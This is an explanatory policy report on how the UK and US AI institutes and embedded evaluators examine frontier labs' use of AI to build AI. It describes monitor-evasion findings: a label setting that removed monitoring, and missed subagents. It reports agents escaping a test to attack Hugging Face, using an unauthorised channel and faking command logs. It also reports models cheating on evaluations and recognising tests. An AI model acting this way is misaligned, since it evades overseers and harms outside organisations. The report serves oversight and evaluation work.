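# Government evaluation of frontier AI systems used to build further AI systems

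## How AI is used to build AI, and who in government examines it

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They now use their own models to write code, run experiments and, in some projects, test ideas for the next generation of models. Much of this work happens before any product reaches the public.

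Governments want to know how far companies have gone in using AI to build AI, because it could speed the arrival of abilities with criminal or military uses and because few people outside the companies can observe it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is mainly responsible for examining this in the United Kingdom, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the United States. Both are technical bodies, not regulators, and test models with the companies' consent.

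### What building a model involves

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts until the network predicts text well, and then adjusts further until it performs tasks well. Researchers begin with ideas, such as a change to the network's design, a new source of data or a different way of rewarding good answers. Engineers turn each idea into code, and the team tries it at small scale first, because most ideas fail and a full training run occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Ideas that work go into the main run, which engineers have to watch because hardware breaks and software crashes. Staff then evaluate what the model can do and how it behaves. These steps do not always happen in this order, since evaluation results prompt new ideas and teams also test models during training.

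*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of building AI between the two main research jobs at frontier companies. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which projects get computing time. Research engineers write code, keep experiments running, fix bugs, find efficiency gains, assemble datasets and build the simulated environments in which models practise. The report grew out of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. At that time, AI helped most with the engineers' work. One researcher there said that on well-chosen tasks a model did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a frontier company had used internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for future models, far more than he could have made himself. Developers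 were also using language models to filter training data, grade solutions and assess answers during safety training, all of which people once had to do.

By late 2026, AI had also begun to do some of the scientists' share of the work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026 describes current practice. AI agents, which are systems that use tools such as a code editor to carry out tasks with many steps, write and run code, repair research infrastructure and conduct experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

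Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that people at the company wrote the code from 2021 to 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 worked with agents that could write and edit entire files. An OpenAI employee said the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with people directing the experiments and AI systems running them (Scribner, 2026, *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*).

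### Automation, the feedback loop and a disputed term

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do part of the work of building new AI systems. Many sources call it automated AI R&D, but they define its scope differently. AISI describes a growing delegation of research work, which suggests that people hand over whole tasks. Toner and colleagues count any use of AI that accelerates progress in the field, including code-completion tools. They choose not to distinguish tools that make researchers faster from tools that replace them. A claim that a company has automated its research therefore means little without details of how much of the work is automated and how it is supervised.

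Automating AI research could create a feedback loop in which a more capable model does more research, which produces a still more capable model. The loop would be powerful in large part because software is easy to copy. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* points out that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, whereas AI researchers running in parallel could add the equivalent of millions. Each better generation would enlarge that workforce. The mathematician I. J. Good imagined the end point in 1964 and called it an "intelligence explosion". In GovAI's version, years of progress would happen in months or less.

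However, research labour is only one of the inputs to AI progress. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, also lists computing power and data, and AI assistance does not directly supply more of either. The easiest discoveries also come first, and later experiments all share the same limited stock of chips. Experts at the Georgetown workshop reached no consensus on whether progress would accelerate or level off. AISI also calls the outcome uncertain and sees reasons for both a slowdown and a speed-up.

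Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same. In the strict sense, the loop runs without people. AISI reserves the term for full automation that needs no human intervention, and Scribner reserves it for a model that builds better versions of itself without human guidance. The UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, used it this way before a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026, when he spoke of "systems that could build themselves without human control" (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). Anthropic calls the strict sense "full" recursive self-improvement.

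Other writers apply the term to what is already happening. *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a project page from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, describes RSI as "emerging in tangible ways" while AI systems automate parts of their own development. Linch places the world in the "early-to-middle stages" of RSI.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) has begun in the loose sense that AI helps build AI, but not in the strict sense that it does so without people. Two officials who agree on every fact could therefore disagree about whether RSI has begun. A government that promised to act once it began would already be late under the loose definition. Under the strict one it might wait forever, since a developer could avoid meeting the definition by keeping one person in the process to approve the agents' decisions. The strict definition also leaves unclear whether it refers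 to human involvement or human control. A company's staff might take no part in the daily research and still be able to stop it, or many of them might take part without understanding it well enough to steer it.

### Four risks

According to AISI's primer, faster AI research brings dual-use capabilities sooner, such as those that help an attacker break into networks or misuse biology, and may leave evaluators too little time to measure a new model, assess its risks and try out safeguards. AISI had found in its cyber tests that the length of tasks models could complete by themselves was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, Woollacott reported, the doubling time had fallen below five months. That change raises annual growth in task length from a little under threefold to more than fivefold. With a five-month doubling time, the length of tasks the newest models can complete would grow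 by about half during a three-month assessment. These figures concern only hacking, and they do not show that automating AI research caused the change.

People may also lose track of how AI systems are built. Although researchers could in principle check everything an AI system contributes, Toner and colleagues write that researchers already struggle to understand the output of today's systems, and that automation would leave them with fewer human-readable records and less time to read them, in companies that compete on speed. An engineer who approved an agent's training code, rather than writing it, may not know why each part is there and will then have more trouble finding the cause when a model misbehaves. Technical safeguards are a weak substitute for that understanding at present. AISI has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof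 they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Flaws can pass from one model generation to the next. AISI notes that each generation shapes its successor more as AI systems do more of the work. If a model that grades answers tends to give high scores to confident but wrong ones, training will reward the successor for producing them. If a model writes the training environments, the successor will learn from any mistakes they contain.

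Some participants at the Georgetown workshop had a worse fear, that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not want, might use its place in the research process to further those goals. Such goals could arise by accident in training, or a malicious person could cultivate them. Toner and colleagues present this as speculative. The grading example does not depend on a model being misaligned, and developers already rely on models as judges at very large scale.

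A company may have a powerful model that the public doesn't know about. Researchers often start working with new models before release, and if research accelerates, the gap between the best internal model and the best public one may grow. Outsiders then have less chance to help manage the risks, and the leading companies gain power over everyone else. Toner and colleagues warn of "major strategic surprise", in which a huge acceleration happens in secret and has few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside the company. Pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders examine a model before its public release, does not by itself address this risk, since a developer can use a model internally for months beforehand or never release it. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, the AI Security Institute's statement of 12 October 2026, acknowledges that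 risks now emerge earlier, during development itself.

### What an evaluator can examine

In the most familiar kind of evaluation, an evaluator gives a model tasks and scores the results. In tests that the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2025, models completed hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023. The wider set of tests included simplified versions of AI research. Such results are evidence of what models can do under test conditions. Evaluators can also look for tendencies. In April 2026, AISI described its methods for checking whether a model would sabotage AI safety research.

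Scores still need careful interpretation. *Updates on AISI's work*, the AI Security Institute's running list of publications, includes the findings that models cheated in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations and that raising the cap on computing power changes the ability a test records. Even a sound score does not show how much research the company has handed to the model.

To learn how a company uses AI to build AI, an evaluator has to examine its research process. Useful internal records include how much code agents write, which experiments they start, how much computing time they receive, and how often a person reviews or overturns their choices. Interviews with staff can fill in what the records omit. Evaluators can also use this evidence, with more difficulty, to estimate AI's effect on the pace of progress. In 2026, METR, an independent research organisation, used Anthropic's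 internal evidence in this way to estimate how far AI had sped up the company's research, as Linch recounts.

The weakness of such evidence is that the company holds it. Part of what METR relied on remains redacted, so readers cannot check that part. Toner and colleagues add that experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so the same data may not change any of their minds. Fuller access would not remove this difficulty.

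An evaluator can also examine the company's controls, which are meant to catch or stop an AI system that does something it should not. They include software that monitors agents, limits on what agents can access, rules about which actions need a person's approval, and security against theft. A written policy is evidence of what the company intends, but testers can get stronger evidence by attacking the controls, playing the part of a misbehaving agent to see whether anyone notices. AISI's Control Red Team does this work, and in July 2026 it published early lessons from attacks on frontier companies' internal monitors. A successful attack proves that a gap exists, but if an attack fails, the monitor may still miss methods the testers did not think of.

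None of these types of evidence can replace the others. A model's high score on AI research tasks does not show whether its developer lets it launch training runs unattended. The company's logs might show this, but not whether a monitor would catch the model tampering with the training data.

### The two institutes

The UK government founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, around the time it hosted the international AI Safety Summit, and built it out of its Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) says that AISI's three functions are to evaluate advanced AI systems, carry out safety research, and help companies, governments and the public exchange information. AI research automation was within its remit from the start, since the paper says that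 evaluations might track the ability to use AI systems "to create more powerful systems". The paper also says that AISI is not a regulator, does not declare any system safe, is not responsible for decisions to release models, and exchanges information with companies on a voluntary basis.

AISI, the AI Security Institute, is now a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has more than 100 technical staff and tells prospective recruits that it has "priority access to top models". Ministers also listen to it. Its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), dated 29 November 2026, reached Burnham the day before he addressed the committee. He read aloud a passage saying that companies now use AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development" (reproduced in Byrne,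 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce agency that develops technical standards and measurement methods. The department set it up as the US AI Safety Institute after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. In April 2024 it agreed to test models jointly with its British counterpart, and later that year the two evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in June 2025. It took its present name after a presidential order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, as Leong (2026) reported in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* on 30 September 2026. NIST revised its topic page, *Super intelligence*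 (2017), the same day, but the page still lists NIST's work as research, testing, guidelines and standards. Some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, and its adoption was not a finding about what the models can do. As a standards body, CAISSI can test models, publish guidance and sign agreements with developers, but it cannot license a model, fine a company or block a release.

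As of early December 2026, neither institute can compel a developer to hand over a model, show its research records or admit an inspector. AISI wrote in its October statement that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". In the United States, six companies signed the White House Accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Its commitments are voluntary, and Leong describes it as self-regulation.

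The need for company consent affects some kinds of evidence more than others. A company gives up fairly little by lending out a model it is about to sell, but much more by opening its research records or letting outsiders attack its monitors. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues found that outside knowledge of AI research automation depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary company disclosures, and that the first transparency laws for frontier developers did not focus on this automation.

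## The case for government testing under voluntary agreements

The first argument for testing under voluntary agreements is that governments have relevant knowledge that companies lack. To judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, a tester has to know which steps defeat most people who try, and states keep much of that knowledge secret. A company can hire biologists and hackers, but it cannot buy intelligence reports. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, explains how the institute uses such knowledge. Staff work out a path from something a model can do, such as write a certain kind of code, to a harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, and then design tests for the steps along it. Doing this in detail often takes highly sensitive information about the path and the people who might follow it.

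Public evaluators also have no product to sell, whereas a developer testing its own model has already spent a great deal on it and usually has a launch date in mind. AISI's staff gain nothing from a good score, and they can choose which risks to examine as long as ministers allow it.

Companies also benefit from voluntary testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release tests of frontier models. A developer that learns of a weakness before launch can fix it before criminals find it. The institute cannot fine the company or block the launch, so the company risks little by handing over a model in the form that reveals the most. On this view, companies would be less candid with evaluators who could punish them, and good tests depend on that candour.

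AISI declines to certify models as safe because it judged in 2024 that the science was too young. That year it also described an evaluation as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities.

### What the companies hand over

The United States signed its first testing agreements on 29 August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. They gave the centre now called CAISI access to major new models before and after public release, and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May 2026. By then, the 2024 agreements were continuing under updated memorandums of understanding, according to a government spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Such memorandums set down what two parties intend to do, usually without binding them in law.

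Under the May agreements the centre tests models before release, can assess them again afterwards, and carries out related research. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading unreleased models. The announcement does not specify which models a company must offer or how long before launch.

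The second omission matters because thorough tests are slow. AISI described three levels of testing in 2024. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including the time staff need to check and report the results. If these tests show a worrying jump in ability, specialists spend one to two weeks drawing out the model's best performance by hand and looking for new ways around its safeguards. The most thorough level takes several weeks, during which experts attack the model and the institute may run trials comparing people working with and without the model's help. If a company delivers a model ten days before launch, AISI will probably have time only for the automated tests.

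AISI generally asks for models that are likely to match or beat the best existing ones. It uses the amount of computing power that went into training a model as one rough guide, and admits that this approach could miss other systems that pose a risk.

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Commercial models refuse many dangerous requests, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done what the user asked. Someone who stole the model or found a way past the refusals would soon find out. AISI tests in a similar way. Its *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes cyber evaluations with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. In one test under these conditions, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. An outsider with an ordinary customer account cannot run tests like these, so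 access to models with fewer safeguards may be a more useful part of an agreement than early access.

The May agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which are secure government systems that only cleared staff can use. Evaluators there can ask questions that an attacker could learn from even without the answers, and can check the model's answers against secret material. However, they may not be able to tell the developer exactly why its model alarmed them.

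Specialists from other agencies can take part through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the centre set up in November 2024 and convenes. Its members include officials from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. Without such a group, a nuclear weapons laboratory that wanted to examine a model's physics answers would have to negotiate terms with each developer. NIST writes that evaluators from across government regularly give feedback through the taskforce. It describes any resulting changes to the models as voluntary, so a company can still release a model that receives a bad report.

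The public learns much less than the company does. NIST's announcement gives the number of evaluations but not their results. When AISI was new, techUK (2024), the trade association for British technology firms, reported that the institute would keep its detailed results and methods private to prevent manipulation. The reason is sound, since a developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them. AISI has since published accounts of many tests, including its cyber evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026. But readers cannot repeat a test whose tasks are secret, so they have to rely on the evaluator's judgement.

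Companies can also stop taking part, and NIST's announcement mentions no penalty for leaving. A company could usually limit or avoid testing without formally leaving. It could send a model late, keep the model's safeguards on, or not disclose a model it plans to use only internally.

### AISI's agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft

AISI's memorandum with Google DeepMind, of 11 December 2025, expanded an existing collaboration and focuses more on research than the US agreements do. Google DeepMind said it would share models, data and ideas with the institute, and that their joint research topics would include ways to monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such monitoring is relevant to automated AI research because a developer that leaves agents to run experiments overnight may rely on their written reasoning to find out what they were trying to do.

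Microsoft reached its agreement with the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 5 May 2026, the day the US government announced its own agreement with the company. AISI says the work covers evaluating high-risk capabilities, testing safeguards, and researching how society can withstand the effects of AI. AISI also works with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models, and describes both collaborations as voluntary.

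The British and American institutes can pool some of what they obtain. Their partnership provides for joint tests, shared access to models, and staff exchanges. In July 2026 they jointly assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models.

### What Executive Order 14409 added

Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which President Trump signed in June 2026, created a second route to government testing, under the national security agencies and for cyber abilities alone. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, describes a process in which a small group of national security officials builds a classified benchmark of advanced cyber abilities. A model that reaches a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier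 model", and the government then asks a participating developer to make it available for up to 30 days. This happens before the developer first releases the model to "trusted partners", such as critical infrastructure firms, that get early access to the most advanced models.

This scheme is still voluntary, but it goes beyond the CAISSI agreements in two ways. It ties the request for a model to a measured ability, where the published CAISSI terms leave the choice of models open, and it gives evaluators a fixed period of thirty days, which would cover AISI's first two levels of testing and perhaps the third. Someone has to run the benchmark before anyone can know that a model is covered, so the scheme also depends on some earlier access.

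Liu's main criticism is that the director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, both helps to set the standard and makes the final decision on which models meet it. No outside expert can catch a mistake. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, should assess the standard, while officials with security clearances still make the final decision. These centres do not depend on developers for money and already have secure buildings and technical staff. Liu accepts that the extra step would take time. She also objects that the order contains no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, and wants NIST to write them.

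Outsiders have little chance of settling such questions. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities but chose not to release it. There are good reasons to keep a hacking benchmark secret, but the reasons for withholding the rules for choosing trusted partners are less clear.

The order adds little for AI research automation. Its benchmark measures cyber ability, and its 30-day period is counted back from a release, so the period would not apply to a model that a developer kept for its own researchers.

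### How far the agreements cover AI research automation

None of the published US terms mentions AI systems used to build further AI systems. The May announcement refers throughout to national security, and the centre's remit, which the Commerce Department set out in June 2025, focuses on cyber, biological and chemical risks. However, the two institutes included software and AI development tasks when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 together in late 2024, and NIST describes the 2026 agreements as flexible enough to respond quickly to new advances. CAISI can therefore probably test a model's skill at AI research if the developer agrees, but no published term commits a developer to helping with such a test.

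The companies' own safety policies cover automated AI research, a danger that the published terms of their US government testing leave out. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve developers had published safety policies by December 2025, including all five companies with US testing agreements. The policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must take precautions, for abilities that include automated AI research and help in making biological weapons.

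AISI has paid the subject more attention. In 2024 it funded Epoch AI, a research group, to interview AI researchers about the automation of their work. The researchers made different predictions and suggested ways to evaluate the relevant abilities. AISI's 2026 work on sabotage of safety research and on companies' internal monitors comes closer to the research process, and both projects need the companies' cooperation. AISI's published summary of the Microsoft agreement includes "high-risk capability evaluation", which could include AI research, but AISI does not say whether it does.

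Even read generously, these agreements leave a gap because they mainly provide for testing models. To cover automation properly, an agreement would also need terms for the company's internal research records. It would need a timetable that didn't depend on product launches, since a company may change how it does research several times between launches. It would also need stricter secrecy rules than a model test does, because the records would reveal which research ideas the company was pursuing.

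### AISI's proposals for the development stage

AISI's statement of 12 October 2026 concerns the period before a model is ready for release. Three weeks earlier, at the United Nations General Assembly, Burnham had committed the UK to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. AISI took on part of that task. It wrote that recent progress had outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk and oversee their systems, and it called for new technical practices and controls during development. It wants to work these out with developers and other technical bodies, including CAISSI.

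Events that summer had shown why the earlier stage matters. In July, agents that OpenAI was running internally escaped the limits of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, according to *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter from Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee.

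AISI hopes that developers will first accept the practices and that the practices will later inform formal technical standards. Standards often gain force when public buyers write them into contracts or laws refer to them. Engineers who build frontier models would also help write the rules, which should make the rules more practical. However, careful companies are the most likely to adopt a voluntary practice, and AISI would still need their permission to check whether they follow it.

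The AI Security Institute's primer of 30 November discusses what developers could do about automation and what evidence would help governments and the public track it. Given the risks the primer describes, some of that evidence must show governments what share of the work AI does and how the pace of development compares with the time their own evaluations take. Governments would also want early notice if a company began to let AI set research priorities or judge results.

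Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers some evidence on the same questions. It reports three measures: the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that AI performs, how well people can oversee and interrupt agents on the company's systems, and how the company divides its computing power. The measures are most useful together. If AI's share of the work doubled while oversight stayed the same, an official would have reason to ask questions that neither figure would prompt alone. A rising share of computing power devoted to developing new models might be the first sign that the company was about to move faster.

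Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check such figures. AISI and CAISI could ask every company they work with for the same three figures under a revised memorandum. The companies would need to use common definitions, because two that count AI's share of the work differently could report very different numbers for similar practices.

### When a company declines

Access can lapse easily, as AISI's did in September 2026. The White House had asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, according to press reports that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported on 25 September that AISI would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and that Anthropic was declining to submit one for the second time in a month. Access returned after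 17 days, which by AISI's own timetable is long enough to miss a standard assessment entirely.

AISI depends on the consent of both the company and the company's home government. CAISI needs only the company's consent, though it is more exposed to political direction from Washington.

Selective withholding of models is probably a more serious danger than short interruptions. A company has least reason to share a model when it expects an embarrassing result, or when the model gives it an advantage it wants to keep secret. If companies hold back mainly those models, evaluators will form too favourable a picture of the industry, and nobody outside the companies will be able to tell. On 4 September, three weeks before the dispute became public, Onwurah wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to ask whether the government still considered voluntary commitments sufficient after the Hugging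 Face attack, or was considering statutory requirements.

AISI did not change its position after losing access. In its October statement, made within days of access being restored, it said it was not seeking to impose requirements. There is a practical case for that restraint. A British law could not easily have solved the September problem, because a company that obeyed it would have had to defy a White House request and might have chosen to delay its British launch instead. A company forced to hand over a model might also withhold the help that makes a test informative, such as a version without safeguards or advice from engineers who know how to get the best out of the model. A well-drafted law could require both, but officials would find it hard to prove that a company's help had been half-hearted.

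Without early access, evaluators could still test any model after its public release. They could also download open-weight models, whose developers have published the numbers that make them work. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A government that lost all cooperation could therefore still track such abilities, with some delay. This fallback is much weaker for AI research automation, because a downloaded model doesn't include a record of how its developer did the research.

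Cavanaugh and Camilleri answer the objection differently, by advising AISI to depend less on privileged access. They suggest it help build a British industry of AI testing firms and work on neglected research problems, such as how to trace what an agent has done. Several other national institutes already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, and they think a body that belongs to neither AI superpower could act as an honest broker. These are sensible uses for a skilled public team, but none of them would give an evaluator access to an unreleased model or a company's research records, so proposing them concedes much of the objection.

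The case for voluntary testing is strongest when a model is close to launch and the company also wants to avoid the danger, such as a hacking ability it has failed to notice. Testing for the automation of research depends more on the company's goodwill. The company already knows how much of its work it has handed to AI, so it learns little from the evaluation, and it may have no upcoming launch for which it wants a good report. A company may volunteer such information anyway, as Anthropic did with its figures, but Anthropic also chose what to measure and when to publish it.

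## The case for independent evaluators working inside the companies

Supporters of embedded evaluation want independent assessors to work inside frontier developers with nearly the same access as employees, so they can inspect live systems and internal records and question staff. They argue that the danger from a company's internal use of a model depends on things that testing the finished model does not reveal: which systems the model can reach, which of its actions the company monitors, and what engineers do when a monitor raises an alarm.

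Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same argument and adds that a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than when doing real work. Apollo is a safety organisation that looks for signs that models secretly work against their developers.

The first trial of embedded evaluation supports the argument. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor its internal agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that the monitors covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Changing one setting removed the label, and the activity was no longer monitored. The monitors also missed subagents, the helpers that an agent starts to do part of its task, and basic tricks worked against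 them even when they were given warning of the attack. Anthropic fixed the subagent bug within a day. METR called the labelling flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know the company's infrastructure, and a tester who had only the model could not have found it.

A company's own figures are a poor substitute for independent evaluation because a very high overall monitoring rate can still leave out the activity that matters most. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic went unmonitored, but the monitors that read its models' written reasoning were not running on the cyber evaluations in which agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

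METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. They planned two days on site and needed six. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques for faking the record of their own commands. Evaluators already working inside a company when something goes wrong would know its systems and would have already agreed their access with the company. In October 2026, METR also reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

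Some warning signs appear only during training. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the model wrote that it might be facing a test in 2% of cases at the start of one stage of training and in more than 20% by the end. A model can later stop writing such thoughts down while still acting on them. An evaluator who sees only the finished model can't tell whether a bad tendency is gone or just hidden.

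### Seven choices in designing an assessment

Charnock and colleagues' paper, which GovAI published on 21 September 2026, divides the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms govern their work, what they publish, and whom they tell about serious problems.

The authors recommend that assessments cover at least three areas. First, evaluators should check whether monitors see the important activity, recognise harm and alert someone in time to prevent it. Second, they should test whether agents can escape their restrictions or obtain computing power and passwords that their tasks do not require. Nobody had piloted this kind of assessment when the paper appeared. Third, they should examine models for misaligned behaviour throughout training and use, and assess whether today's methods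 of preventing it will still work on models three, six and twelve months away.

From this minimum, a government could learn a good deal about whether a company controls its agents, but much less about how much research the agents do. An embedded team can study that too. METR did so at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on staff numbers, training compute and AI use, among other things, before reaching the estimate in the article's title. Charnock and colleagues list a related use for later, checking whether a company keeps to any future limit on using AI to accelerate AI development.

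Evaluators would draw on systems, staff and documents, because each can expose errors in the others. For example, a written policy may require a person to review every serious alarm, while the logs show a backlog and the engineer on duty explains that a filter discards most alarms before anyone reviews them. Staff may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations elsewhere when evaluators are present. Under the proposal, evaluators would have the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. The company should grant requests for further information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should give to the evaluator.

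The authors favour having evaluators inside the company continuously, because companies keep changing their agents' tools, permissions and monitors, so a finding can soon be out of date. If the company decides when visits happen, it may also invite evaluators when it expects a good result. Unannounced inspections, which nuclear and food inspectors use, would avoid this, but a developer might need time to vet visitors and prepare secure equipment. Where continuous assessment is not yet possible, the authors accept regular visits of flexible length as a temporary arrangement, with extra visits after serious incidents or major changes.

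Before work starts, the evaluators and the company should agree on access, secrecy, independence and legal protection. Evaluators might use company laptops, take no copies away and observe a waiting period before joining a competitor. In return, the company would promise not to sue them for good-faith testing within the agreed scope.

Evaluators should publish detailed reports at least quarterly, including their evidence, their uncertainties and any recommendations the company has not addressed. The company could remove narrowly defined sensitive information but not findings it dislikes, and evaluators would state whether the removals affect their conclusions. The company would publish a response and a plan. A named senior employee would be accountable for acting on the findings, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body.

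Developers have reasons to hesitate to host evaluators, who may overhear research secrets and whose records could become evidence in court. A US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments are voluntary, a company that hosts evaluators takes on a legal risk that a more secretive rival avoids. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers will largely have to accept this risk, since an assessment that could never uncover wrongdoing would provide no assurance. They also argue that on-site access can be safer than remote access, which may require a company to send login credentials over the internet.

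### Checking a developer's safety claims

A team with broad access still needs to know what to look for. Apollo Research proposes that third parties assess training runs themselves or verify the safety claims that developers make about them. Its pilot at OpenAI uses four such claims, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning attempts to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls.
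2. Strong tests and attacks do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

The advantage of this approach is that evidence can prove the developer wrong. One training environment that rewarded a model for disabling a monitor would refute the claim about incentives, and one logged attempt to disable a monitor would refute the claim about internal use. Confirming any of the four claims is much harder, because evaluators can look at only some of the training data and logs.

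The claims also depend on one another. If a model can plan subversion without leaving readable traces, clean test results and logs are weak evidence that it never tried. The strength of Apollo's other conclusions will therefore depend partly on what it concludes about detectability. In the first stage of the pilot, Apollo gets selected models and saved versions from training, along with relevant training data, evaluation results, and records of what monitors flagged. Researchers are also available to explain this material.

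A government could use the same method for AI research automation. A developer might state that no agent can start a large training run without a person's approval, or that people review every change agents make to the code that grades new models. An embedded evaluator could try to find an exception to either claim.

### The September pledges and the terms that followed

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He committed Anthropic to doing so whatever other companies did. Evaluators would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains models, according to the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Amodei promised them desks, company laptops and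 permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 12 September by pledging "employee level" access.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes fairly close to the pledge. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), though it can require some redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

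OpenAI chose a set of narrower pilots. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research; METR; Transluce, which studies the behaviour of AI agents; and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Each has an agreed scope and receives the resources OpenAI considers relevant to that scope. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

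| Arrangement | Access and length | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six staff with employee-like access, company equipment and workspace; Amodei pledged ongoing access | METR publishes its assessments; Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data, records and monitors | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
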